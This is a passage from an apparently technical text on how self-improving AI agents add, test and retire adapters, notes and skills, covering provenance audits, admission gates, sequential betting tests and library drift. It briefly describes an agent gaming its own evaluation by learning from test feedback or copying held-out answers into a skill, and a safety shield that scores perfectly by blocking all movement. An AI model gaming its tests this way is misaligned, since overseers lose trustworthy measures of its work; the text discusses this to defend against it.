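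To test expansion, Shi and colleagues trained a fourth adapter for computing with code and registered it with a name and a description. They left the base model and the other three adapters unchanged. The score on MegaScience, which resembles the new adapter's training data, rose from 26.5 to 29.0. SciBench, a set of university science problems, went from 40.0 to 40.5, and DS-1000, a data-science coding test, from 14.0 to 16.0. On GAIA, a general test for assistants, the score rose by 1.0 point, but the paper's standard errors on GAIA are almost five points. That result is weak evidence that the new adapter did no serious damage, and it isn't evidence of improvement. The researchers chose to add this adapter, too, so the experiment shows that an insertion can work but doesn't test whether an agent can tell when one is needed.

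In the same work, when the demands on report writing changed, the researchers trained the existing writing adapter further instead of adding a second one. In the setup where the surrounding code fixed the order of the adapters, scores rose by 2.4 points on one report-writing benchmark and 1.2 on another. Further training seems the better choice when the job is the same and only the standard has changed, since two writing adapters would both be candidates for every report.

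When Shi and colleagues divided the work more finely, with separate labels for finding evidence and checking it, small changes in the labelling rules moved the same step from one label to the other. An agent choosing between adapters for these two labels would probably face the same ambiguity. Shi and colleagues list as open questions how many adapters an agent can reliably tell apart, and whether repeated additions will change its choices even if the old adapters stay fixed.

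### Checking an adapter's origin before using it

Without dependable records, people can pick faulty adapters from public collections. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) set out to measure how much a model forgets as adapters accumulate. They merged public adapters one after another into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model. Two of their six candidates turned out to be faulty.

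One adapter was listed as a code specialist but had almost no effect. The total size of its correction was 0.02, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 for the four sound adapters, and it changed accuracy by less than half a point on every benchmark the researchers tried. The other was listed on its download page as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file specified Llama 3, the previous version, which is the kind of mismatch a dependency lock is meant to prevent. This adapter loaded without an error and changed the model a great deal, with a correction of size 46.

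The audit that Aharon and colleagues propose has two checks. The base model named in the adapter's configuration must exactly equal the model in use. The correction must also be large enough to matter, which they measure over all layers $\ell$ as

$$\Bigl(\sum_\ell\lVert s\,B_\ell A_\ell\rVert_F^2\Bigr)^{1/2}>1.0.$$

Here $s$ is the adapter's scaling factor, and the expression inside the bars is the correction that the adapter adds to one layer. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the correction's squared entries. Any threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 would have rejected the empty adapter and accepted the four sound ones, so the exact value matters little here.

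Skipping the audit made merging look far more destructive than it was. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, simply adding up the four sound adapters lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. With two of them swapped for the faulty ones, the loss was 21.7 points. Aharon and colleagues summarise the inflation as roughly 10 points, though it was 12.4 in this controlled test. Most of it came from the adapter for the wrong base model. Adding that adapter alone to the sound four lowered accuracy from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent, while adding the empty one lowered it by 0.3 points.

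Merging substantially reduced accuracy even with sound adapters. In the main experiment, adding all four together at full strength lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Halving the strength of every adapter raised GSM8K accuracy back to 70.5 per cent and HumanEval accuracy to 56.1 per cent.

That recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because no adapter clearly improved GSM8K when applied alone. The mathematics adapter lowered it by 4.7 points, and the code adapter lowered HumanEval by 3.0, a change within the margin of error. For these two tests, the library had no gap that the adapters could fill, and adding nothing would have worked about as well as the best merge. A creation rule based on the labels "math" and "code" would have added both adapters.

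To see how common such problems are, the researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for adapters for Llama 3.1 and for version 0.3 of Mistral, another open model. They drew 80 further adapters at random from the results, and only 6 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had almost no effect. Search results are therefore a poor guide to compatibility. The figures don't mean that nine in ten public adapters are broken, because many of the 41 probably work on the model they were made for.

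A quick test of behaviour would not have replaced the check on the base model. When the researchers compared outputs on ten short prompts, those from the adapter for the wrong base looked as normal as those from the sound adapters, and the damage appeared only on the full benchmark. The audit does not detect adapters that are merely weak or that contain a hidden backdoor, and a false entry in the configuration file would defeat it. An agent that trains its own adapters has an advantage over a public site because the surrounding software can identify exactly which base model is loaded and record its hash during training.

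### Notes as predictions

Text memories take almost no resources to create, so the temptation to keep everything is much stronger. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the difficulty as having to decide what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, explains that Anthropic uses "agent memory" for knowledge that survives between sessions. The term excludes changes to the weights, anything learned within a single conversation, and the summaries that let a long conversation continue.

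*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. (机器之心 reports nine files instead of 10.) The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see. The two models also differ in general ability, so the comparison can't show that keeping fewer notes caused the better result. More direct evidence about the rule for creating notes comes from a test in which Anthropic gave an older model more explicit instructions about its memory, and its score on one task rose from 0.364 to 0.641. Lorica says older models sometimes needed explicit instructions, such as to read existing notes, test assumptions and save verified findings. Stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules, so an operator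 should probably retest the instructions whenever the base model changes.

A wrong note can do lasting harm because the agent keeps acting on it. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly went the wrong way because of an incorrect note about a location, until an offline review of its past activity revealed the mistake. In such a review, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", the agent rereads its logs between tasks, then corrects and reorganises its notes. Reviewing later also helps with the original difficulty, because by then the agent has seen at least some of what happened next.

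Anthropic also tested wikis, in which the agent arranges what it knows into linked pages by topic. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that on 25 questions about company documents, a wiki combined with search met 61 per cent of the grading criteria, compared with 53 per cent for search alone. The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where one document usually held the answer. According to Lorica, a wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

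Creation becomes riskier when several agents write to the same place. In a contract analysis task, agents that updated a shared table at the same time preserved 41 of 57 required facts. Giving each contract its own page, with the terms quoted word for word, preserved all 57. Separately addressable pieces therefore help even before anyone needs to delete or restore one, because they stop simultaneous writers from overwriting each other.

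An agent that adds notes to its memory but never revises them can do worse than one with no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent with an append-only memory scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Four limits on creation

An operator can limit creation before any candidate reaches its admission tests. The limits belong in the code around the model, where the agent cannot decide to make an exception.

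Requiring a minimum amount of evidence makes the system less likely to add a component in response to chance failures. Suppose the accounts agent fails on 5 per cent of invoices at random, and ten suppliers send twenty invoices each. Each supplier has about a 7.5 per cent chance of three or more failures, so the chance that at least one supplier reaches three is about 54 per cent. An agent that writes a new skill after three failures from one supplier would therefore be more likely than not to write one for a problem that doesn't exist. Requiring five failures cuts that chance to about 2.5 per cent. It also delays the skill, and the delay may be too long when each failure is expensive. In that case, a person can approve the skill sooner. The failures should also come from separate events, since five retries of one bad scan are a single piece of evidence.

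A rate limit keeps the agent from creating components faster than the operator can test them. If the operator can test five candidates a week and the agent proposes twenty, the queue grows by fifteen every week, and someone will eventually be tempted to approve candidates without testing them. SEMA's limit of one adapter per layer for each task is a kind of rate limit, but it depends on where one task ends and the next begins. An agent in continuous use has no such boundaries, so a limit per day or per hundred tasks is more practical. The limit should also count large edits, or the agent can avoid it by adding new material to old skills.

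A cap on the size of the library is useful only if the rule also specifies what happens when the library is full. When full, Celik and colleagues' system trains over its least-used adapter, destroying the old version. GLAM averages the new component into a group. Refusing the new component or moving an old one to the archive preserves much more for a later investigation. A tight cap need not reduce accuracy much. On ImageNet-R, GLAM scored 71.7 per cent with one group, 74.2 with ten and 73.2 with fifteen.

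The right size for a component library probably depends more on the router than on storage. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each attempt. Those six included the right rule in 40 of the 154 attempts for which it was available. Adding components to such a library mostly increases competition for the few places that get loaded, so an operator could lower the cap on library size until the router reliably finds the right component.

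Finally, the system should refuse any component that arrives without its provenance. At creation, the minimum is:

- the failures or inputs that triggered it, with any scores and thresholds;
- the existing components the system tried first, and why an edit would not do;
- the component it started from, if any;
- the base model, identified by a hash where possible;
- the process or person that proposed it.

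The agent can write the reason for rejecting an edit, because that is a judgement. The surrounding software should fill in the rest from its own logs. The faulty Llama adapter had two descriptions of its base model, and the one most users would read first was wrong.

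## Testing a component before it is activated

An admission gate is the test that a candidate component must pass before it joins the active set. Until then the candidate stays in storage, where the router cannot choose it. Monitoring begins after activation and checks for signs that a component is doing harm. For version 1.4.0 of read-invoice, a gate might run the new version on 200 old invoices whose totals the office already knows. Monitoring would count the corrections staff make once the new version handles real invoices. The gate can stop a faulty version before the office pays anyone the wrong amount, but it covers only the kinds of invoice included in the test. Monitoring covers every invoice that arrives, but it can detect mistakes only after they happen.

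### What happens without a gate

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through 50 command-line tasks five times and write new skills after each round. When every skill was admitted, the success rate rose from 48 per cent in the first round to 62 in the third, then fell to 50 as the library grew to 179 skills. When new skills had to pass a gate, the success rate rose every round and reached 72 per cent with only 37 active skills. Deleting the harmful skills afterwards recovered little of the loss, because the agent had seen them when writing later skills.

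The gate has four parts. First, a program checks the file's format. The agent then attempts 14 held-out tasks, which were not used to write the skills, with and without the new skill. The skill fails if it lowers the success rate. Next, a language model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions with other skills and unsafe advice. Finally, a joint test adds skills to the active set one at a time and keeps each one only if the whole set performs better with it. Leaving out the held-out tasks lowered the final success rate by 10 points, leaving out the joint test lowered it by 8, leaving out the language model's review by 4, and leaving out the format check by 2.

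These results come from the same 50 tasks that supplied the skills, and their confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. On 25 separate tasks, the gated library scored 44 per cent and three hand-written skills scored 32 per cent, a difference of three tasks. Fourteen held-out tasks are also too few to catch a mildly harmful skill. If each version attempts each task once, a skill that lowers the true success rate from 50 to 45 per cent will pass nearly half the time.

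Other studies differ on how strict a gate has to be. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), the score fell by 11.5 points when the gate checked only that a skill ran correctly and a teacher model no longer reviewed its content. The gate mattered much less in *FlowEvo* (2026), which used simulated household tasks. Corrupting a fifth of the success labels that the gate relied on lowered the success rate from 85.6 to 83.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. A second check during use caught the harmful skills that the gate had let through.

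A less strict test is therefore reasonable where mistakes do little harm and monitoring detects them quickly. The accounts office could use one for a new reminder letter template, but a skill that pays suppliers needs the stricter test.

### A gate and a detector on the same robot

Qin and colleagues tested a gate and an after-the-fact detector under the same conditions. Their simulated robot has six tasks, such as picking up an object, stacking blocks and seating a nut on a peg. The gate experiment used the hardest task, in which two arms insert a peg into a hole in a plate. The robot's skill modules are neural networks that learn by trial and error.

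Each run had 13 rounds of training, and each round produced a candidate version of the modules. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 the researchers swapped the candidate for a damaged one, which they made by adding random noise to the weights. They repeated the run with four random seeds (numbers that set some of the random choices in training), which gave twelve damaged candidates for each of three arms:

| Arm | What happens to a candidate | Damaged candidates caught | Average fall in reward |
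|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | It always goes live | None | 14.5% |
| Gate | It goes live only if its average reward is at most 10% below the current version's, over 30 fresh attempts each | 12 of 12, before going live | None |
| Detector | It always goes live, but the old version returns if reward falls more than 15% below its recent level | 9 of 12, after going live | 17.6% |

Reward here is the simulator's running score for progress on the task. The researchers used it because full success is so rare that a damaged module and a sound one may both have zero successes.

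The gate's perfect record on damaged candidates is weak evidence of its reliability, because the researchers had chosen the amount of noise so that these candidates would fail. All twelve lost between 16.0 and 36.4 per cent of their reward, well beyond the 10 per cent limit. The results for clean candidates, those without added noise, are more informative. The gate rejected 22.5 per cent of them, with none rejected on two seeds, 40 per cent on the third and 50 per cent on the fourth. Ordinary training can also make a module worse, so some of these rejections may have been correct, but the experiment could not determine whether they were. An operator who adopts this gate should expect to lose some good updates, and cannot predict how many from one run.

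Without the gate, reward recovered after about one more round of training in eleven of the twelve cases. That delay is tolerable in a simulator, but a robot in a factory might break something during that round.

The detector caught all three damaged versions on three of the seeds and none on the fourth. It compares the latest reward with the median of the previous three rounds and tolerates a fall of up to 15 per cent. The falls on the fourth seed were 9.5, 6.0 and 13.4 per cent, so the detector ignored them, as designed. When the researchers later tried weaker noise, the detector never fired at the four lowest levels, even though one seed lost an average of 12.7 per cent. It also never fired on undamaged modules. A lower trigger would catch smaller losses but would probably also set off false alarms.

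Small losses can also add up. If a module lost 7 per cent of its reward in every round, each new version would pass the gate, because it would be within 10 per cent of the one before. The detector would not trigger either, since the reward would never be more than 13.5 per cent below the recent median. After ten rounds the module would have lost half its reward. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this kind of decline bio-creep. In the paper's simulations, it happened regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. As with gradual edits to a written skill, the remedy is to keep the original as a baseline.

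Comparing versions also cannot show that the whole design is poor. In this robot, four separately trained policies took turns on a fixed timetable, and the gate only guarded against that arrangement getting worse. When the researchers used the same training budget for a single policy, its best success rate averaged 95 per cent across the seeds, against 3.3 per cent for the timetable.

### A perfect safety score from a robot that barely moved

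The same study contains a warning about what a test should measure. Qin and colleagues built a shield, a layer of code that checks every movement command and blocks unsafe ones, and then sent it deliberately unsafe commands. On five of the six tasks, the shield removed 98 to 100 per cent of the safety violations. On the two-arm task it removed just 34.9 per cent, partly because it monitored only one arm.

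Violations fell with the shield on because the robot was hardly moving, and it completed no tasks. The configuration had a forbidden zone in the middle of the work area, and whenever the arm came within 8 centimetres of it, the shield replaced the entire command with zeros. The shield did this on 75 to 100 per cent of steps, depending on the task.

The zero success rate is weaker evidence than the blocked commands, because four of the tasks ran with untrained modules and only the two-arm task ever succeeded with the shield off, at a rate of 2 per cent. But the original evaluation would not have exposed the problem even with a well-trained robot. It recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time but not task success, and a shield that blocks everything gets the best possible violation count.

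If the accounts office judges a payment-checking skill only by how many wrong payments get through, a skill that refuses every invoice will pass. Judging an admission gate only by how many bad components get through creates the same problem, because a gate that rejects everything looks ideal. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, included such a gate in an experiment on choosing settings for a numerical program. It never accepted a bad change, but the program solved only 47 per cent of its problems, compared with 78 per cent under a gate that let good changes in. The acceptance criterion therefore needs at least two measures, one for the harm avoided and one for the work completed.

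It also helps to check the tests themselves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on agents that act in the physical world, describes a benchmark in which a robot that does nothing must fail every task, and a known correct solution, where one exists, must pass. The office could likewise check that an empty skill fails its tests and that a skill it already trusts passes them.

### How many runs a comparison needs

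Suppose version 1.3.0 of read-invoice handles 80 per cent of difficult invoices correctly and version 1.4.0 handles 75 per cent. To detect that difference, the office needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

invoices for each version, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The other two numbers set the risk of error. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The result is about 1,100 runs per version. Because the difference is squared, smaller differences quickly become unaffordable:

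| Success rate of the old version | Success rate of the new version | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,100 |
| 80% | 79% | 25,600 |

This test would detect the fall from 80 to 75 per cent only about 7 per cent of the time with 30 runs of each version, the number used in the robot study. A gate that rejects a candidate only when the test shows significant harm would admit the worse version about 93 per cent of the time. Thirty attempts were enough for the robot gate because the damage was large and a running reward provides more information than a success-or-failure result.

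Requiring a candidate to prove that it is better can delay a real improvement. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a gate for robot policies that promotes a candidate outright only if its gain is at least 1.5 times the estimated margin of error. If the old version succeeds in 24 of 30 attempts, a candidate that succeeds in all 30 still falls short of that threshold. It then goes to a second test, in which both versions face the same episodes.

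Pairing the tests, so that both versions process the same invoices, is the easiest way to reduce the number of runs. Invoices that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which version is better. If the versions differ on only 10 per cent of invoices, detecting a five-point drop takes about 310 invoices instead of 1,100. The reduction is smaller for an agent that behaves differently each time it sees the same invoice, because some of the disagreements are then due to chance.

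### Many candidates and repeated looks

A gate that is right about each candidate 95 per cent of the time will still make mistakes if it sees enough of them. If each useless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of admission, the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

after twenty independent tests, and 87 per cent after forty. An agent that proposes five changes a week would reach forty in two months.

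Many self-improving agents follow a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises their score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that rewrote their own instructions, mostly for school mathematics. Each edit was scored on the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether it had helped. In one experiment, the instructions contained a single harmful line. Using the rule usually led to that line's removal, but 30 to 42 per cent of the accepted edits did not help. In another experiment, no large improvement was available. The models still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100 per cent did not help, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

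The proposed replacement treats each test as a series of bets. A candidate starts with a stake of 1. Problems on which both versions are right or both are wrong do not count. On the others, the stake changes by

$$E\leftarrow E\times\begin{cases}1.5 & \text{if only the new version is right}\\ 0.5 & \text{if only the old version is right}\end{cases}$$

and the gate admits the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. If the candidate is no better than the old version, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to one in twenty, however often the tester looks at the running total.

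This last property matters because a tester is tempted to stop testing as soon as the result looks good. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a simulation in which stopping an ordinary paired test at the first passing result raised the rate of false promotions to 16.1 per cent, about three times the intended level. It also reports that none of the systems it compares corrects for multiple testing.

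In the experiment with the harmful line, the betting test accepted the one real improvement and nothing else in every run, and it used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the simple rule. When ZayxShawn made the available improvement smaller, the more cautious betting test gained 14 points, while the simple rule gained 18.

The one-in-twenty limit applies to each candidate separately, so the total number of mistakes can still grow over a long run. Wu and colleagues limit the risk for the whole series by giving each test a shrinking share of a fixed budget. If the budget is $\delta$, test number $k$ may use

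$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

and these shares never add up to more than $\delta$. With a budget of 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent and the tenth gets about 0.05 per cent.

In the numerical experiment, a quick screen of eight comparisons accepted at least one unhelpful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The budgeted test accepted none in 2,000 runs, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Those extra evaluations were not worthwhile when the experiment required more accurate answers from the program, because the quick screen then made no mistakes either. Testing each change at a constant 5 per cent produced no mistakes in either version of the experiment, and it used fewer evaluations than the budgeted test.

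A strict budget makes late improvements hard to accept. In a separate calculation, Wu and colleagues found that the chance of accepting a modest real gain fell from 28.7 per cent at the 5 per cent level to 4.6 per cent at the stricter level used for the tenth test. For most skills in the accounts library, a betting test on each candidate is probably enough. The budget suits the few components whose failure would be very expensive.

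A gate can make few false promotions and still fail to pick the best candidate. An earlier rule made 0.005 to 0.021 false promotions per run, and Yu's stricter margin cut that to 0.001. But on the one training history that Yu measured, every method of choosing a version by its measured score did 5.6 to 10.0 points worse on held-out tasks than taking the last version.

### Why a test set wears out

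The calculations so far assume that the candidates don't adapt to the test. But an agent that learns whether its last attempt passed can use that result to shape the next one, and after enough attempts it may produce a skill that works only on the invoices in the test.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much larger the test set must be to allow for this. Suppose the tester wants to measure accuracy to within $\epsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong about any of $H$ versions. If the developer never sees the results, the test needs

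$$n=\frac{\ln H-\ln\delta}{2\epsilon^2}$$

examples. If the developer sees a pass or fail each time, there are $2^H$ possible histories of results, and each could lead to a different next version. The guarantee has to cover all of them, so $\ln H$ becomes $H\ln 2$. With $\delta$ at 0.0001, the numbers are:

| Use of the test set | Examples for accuracy within 5 points | Examples for accuracy within 1 point |
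|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 versions, results hidden | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 versions, pass or fail shown each time | 6,279 | 156,956 |

As a compromise, the tester can report every failure and replace the test set as soon as one version passes. Until then, the developer has seen only failures, which reveal very little, so the test needs no more examples than it would if the results were hidden. Renggli and colleagues also reduce labelling by having people check only the cases on which two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on at most 10 per cent of cases, about 2,200 labels per version are enough for an estimate accurate to within one percentage point.

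An agent often sees far more of a test result than a pass or a fail. If the accounts agent can read which invoices it got wrong, it could copy the correct totals into the skill, and even the largest numbers in the table would offer no protection. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) recommends either running the final test once per test set or hiding the set completely from the developer. The accounts office can hide its set by keeping the held-out invoices where the agent cannot read them and reporting only whether the skill passed. The surrounding software should count every use of the set, including failed and interrupted tests, and raise an alarm when the set reaches its limit. The agent can then practice on the old invoices.

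Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot alter. Any agent that writes its own components should be firmly prohibited from altering these, because an agent that can edit its own test can in effect skip it.

### When the gate sees only one run

Even with a large, well-hidden test set, the component being tested came from one particular history. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much that history matters. They took two existing methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes for itself after each task, and ran them three times on each of three benchmarks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the results varied more from run to run with the notes than without them. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points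 without the notes and 7.8 with them.

The order of the tasks mattered even more. On the WebArena benchmark, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain that could be chance. With the tasks shuffled, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The usual order happens to begin with easier tasks, so the agent's early notes came mostly from successes. In a real office, invoices arrive in whatever order suppliers send them, not with the easier ones first.

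One of the notes came from a workaround for a map website that sometimes failed to load. The agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over the globe. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and reused it, even for tasks that required the website's own route. The earlier the note appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it. Giving the note-writing step better information about the task and the website recovered 31 per cent of the loss from shuffling. The agent used GPT-5-mini, and a stronger model might write better notes, but Ye and colleagues had already found smaller benefits from these methods than earlier studies had reported with weaker agents.

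A component's result in the test before activation depends on the rest of the library, and the same agent might easily have built a different library. Running more test tasks narrows the uncertainty about how the component performs in its present library, but it can't show how the agent would have performed after a month of different experience. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish approving a fixed model from approving the procedure that trained it. Many test tasks are enough to evaluate a fixed skill, but evaluating a rule for writing skills takes many complete runs, because a single run can be misleading. In the robot study, identical settings produced peak success rates from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent on different seeds.

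On WebArena's map tasks, the standard deviation between runs with the better method was 3.9 points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference between two ways of writing notes takes about ten complete runs of each. The office has only one real history, so the other runs have to come from replaying logged invoices in a sandbox, in several shuffled orders, with the agent starting each time from the same baseline library. It would make sense to run this comparison before changing how the agent writes components, and to use the ordinary gate for each component it then proposes.

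## Retiring components by measured usefulness

A system may later need to retire a component that passed its admission test. This can happen because suppliers change their invoice layouts, a better skill becomes available, or the test was too small to reveal that the component does harm. To choose which components to retire, the system must estimate how much each one helps or hurts. Researchers who built planning programs in the 1980s had to do the same, because some of the rules their programs learned slowed the programs down.

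### When a learned rule costs more than it saves

PRODIGY was a planner, a program that searched for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, processed completed searches to produce control rules, which made the planner skip or prefer certain options. A good rule could save a lot of searching, but the planner had to check every rule's conditions against the current situation, even if the rule turned out not to apply. With enough rules, this checking could take longer than the searching the rules saved. Researchers call this the utility problem, and Steven Minton analysed it in his 1988 thesis on PRODIGY.

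Minton measured the utility of a rule as

$$U=(\text{average saving}\times\text{frequency of use})-\text{average matching cost}.$$

Suppose a rule saves 5 seconds when it applies and takes 0.2 seconds per problem to match. If it applies to one problem in ten, its utility is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 seconds per problem. If it applies to one in fifty, its utility is 0.1 − 0.2, or −0.1 seconds per problem, so deleting it makes the planner faster. Utility depends on how much time the rule saves as well as how often it applies, so rare use alone is no reason to delete a rule.

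PRODIGY/EBL used each new rule immediately and deleted it once the total time spent matching it exceeded the total time it saved. The program measured matching time directly, but it used a single example to estimate the time saved and counted that amount every time the rule applied. It also treated the rules as independent. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) reports that these shortcuts could leave the planner up to ten times slower than before it learned anything.

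Minton's deletion rule, though imperfect, was better than none. Gratch and DeJong tested several ways of choosing rules on three sets of planning problems. One version, which accepted every rule of a kind that another researcher had predicted would always help and never deleted any, produced the slowest planner on all three sets. Adding Minton's deletion rule made the planner faster, but on one set it was still slower than with no learned rules.

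The COMPOSER system measures how useful a rule is given the rules the planner already uses. A rule that saves 5 seconds by itself may save nothing if an existing rule already cuts off the same part of the search. COMPOSER therefore doesn't let candidate rules act at first, and the planner only notes where each would have applied. From one run, COMPOSER calculates every candidate's value by adding up the search time it would have saved and subtracting the time spent matching it.

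COMPOSER decides about a candidate when its average utility $\bar X$ over $n$ problems is far enough from zero:

$$|\bar X|>a\,\frac{V}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $V$ is the standard deviation of the values, and $a$ is about 1.64 for the 90 per cent confidence level used in the experiments. COMPOSER discards a clearly harmful candidate and adopts the best of the clearly useful ones. After each adoption it throws away the statistics on the remaining candidates, because they apply to the old set of rules.

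After training on 100 problems, COMPOSER produced a faster planner than every rival method on each set. On one set it adopted no rules, which was apparently correct, since no available rule seemed to help. PALO, a stricter statistical method, adopted nothing within 100 problems. The researchers had to stop each of its trials after the first adopted rule or 10,000 problems, whichever came first.

COMPOSER can measure the usefulness of its rules from a single run because the rules only remove options. A planner that ignores such a rule explores everything the rule would have cut off, so the record of the run shows what difference the rule would have made. Gratch and DeJong could not do the same for rules that prefer one option to another, because these can lead to paths the planner never explored. Most skills of a language-model agent have the same problem. If read-invoice changes how the accounts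 agent reads a page, the log does not show what the agent would have done without it. Someone has to run the task again with the skill switched off, which Gratch and DeJong thought would take too much computation for their planner.

The drawback of keeping a component has also changed. An agent can read another skill description in very little time, but each one gives it another chance to choose the wrong skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compared several settings in which the agent always had access to good skills written by people, and reported that performance dropped substantially when the agent had to decide which skills to load and find the good ones among distractors.

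### Library drift

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, say that a library has drifted when the agent does worse with it than with no library at all. If $S_t$ is the active set in round $t$ and $p_0$ is the pass rate without skills, drift means that

$$\mathbb E[\text{pass rate}\mid S_t]<\mathbb E[p_0].$$

The paper describes three ways a library can go wrong. In stagnation, skills accumulate but never reach the model. In bloat, there are so many skills that the router chooses badly. In erosion, the system removes useful skills faster than it replaces them. Stagnation does not fit the paper's own definition, because an agent that never uses its skills should do as well as one that has none.

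Their remedy is a system called Ratchet, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe more fully in *Ratchet* (2026). They tested it on 100 short Python problems, drawn from those that the model Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at least once in five attempts. Sixty problems supplied experience and the other forty measured progress. The system repeated these steps for 100 rounds:

1. The router gives each problem one skill or none, and the model writes a single answer without testing it.
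2. The same model, now acting as a critic, labels each failure on the sixty training problems with a short description.
3. If at least three recent failures share a description, the model writes a skill about them. It follows a short authoring guide and adds at most two skills per round.
4. The system scores the skills and retires the poor ones.

The contribution score of a skill $s$ is

$$\hat c(s)=\frac{\text{successes}-\text{failures}}{\text{trials}},$$

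where a trial is an attempt in which the router supplied that skill. Ratchet retires a skill that has at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or below. It also caps the active set at 50. If a new skill would exceed the cap, the system evicts the one with the lowest score. Retired skills stay in storage with their evidence.

Without skills, the model solved 25.8 per cent of the forty held-out problems. Over the last ten rounds with Ratchet, it solved 58.4 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of the system to find out what had produced the gain:

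| Version | Change in pass rate (points) | Problems given a skill | Active at the end | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Ratchet | +32.8 | 73% | 50 | 89 |
| Skills written but never used | +0.2 | 0% | 42 | 15 |
| Router takes the top search result without asking the model | +7.7 | 98% | 42 | 69 |
| No authoring guide | +18.7 | 80% | 50 | 84 |
| Harsh retirement | −1.9 | 19% | 2 | 51 |
| Similar failure labels not merged | +37.4 | 80% | 50 | 76 |
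| No check for failures already covered | +36.3 | 70% | 50 | 94 |
| Cap of 100 | +31.7 | 75% | 100 | 55 |
| Authoring guide rewritten every ten rounds | +37.2 | 74% | 50 | 131 |

The change is the difference between the first ten rounds and the last ten, averaged over three runs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, removing the model's check in the router lowered the result by 25 points and removing the authoring guide lowered it by 14, although they call the guide the most valuable part. Doubling the cap made little difference to the average gain but made the runs vary more, with gains from 17.2 to 44.0 points, compared with 30.3 to 34.3 in the standard version.

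The case for retirement is weaker than the table suggests. No version runs with retirement switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how much retirement contributed or whether an unmanaged library would have drifted. The harsh version both lowered the minimum number of trials from 100 to 20 and raised the retirement threshold from −0.10 to 0, so it is unclear which change did the damage. That version convincingly failed to produce the gain of more than 30 points, but its three runs fell by only 0.5, 2.7 and 2.5 points, which is weak evidence that the library did active harm.

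The cap may have removed more skills than the score threshold did. The standard version made about 10,000 attempts per run. If the router supplied a skill in 73 per cent of them, there were about 7,300 trials, enough for at most 73 skills to reach 100 trials each. Yet the system retired 89 skills and kept 50 active, an average of about 53 trials for each of the 139. The version that never used skills also removed some from its library, although none of them could have earned a score.

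The researchers also tried Ratchet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, using an agent that could run tests and revise its work. The success rate rose from 65 per cent to a peak of 87 per cent within twenty rounds. Peaks overstate progress, because some rounds go well by luck. On the Python problems, for example, the version that never used its skills rose from 28.3 per cent to a peak of 37.5 per cent but made no lasting progress.

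### A useful skill with a bad score

What the contribution score measures depends on the meaning of "success". In Ratchet it means that the model solved the problem, regardless of whether the skill had anything to do with it. If a skill's problems have a pass rate of $p$, its score therefore tends towards

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

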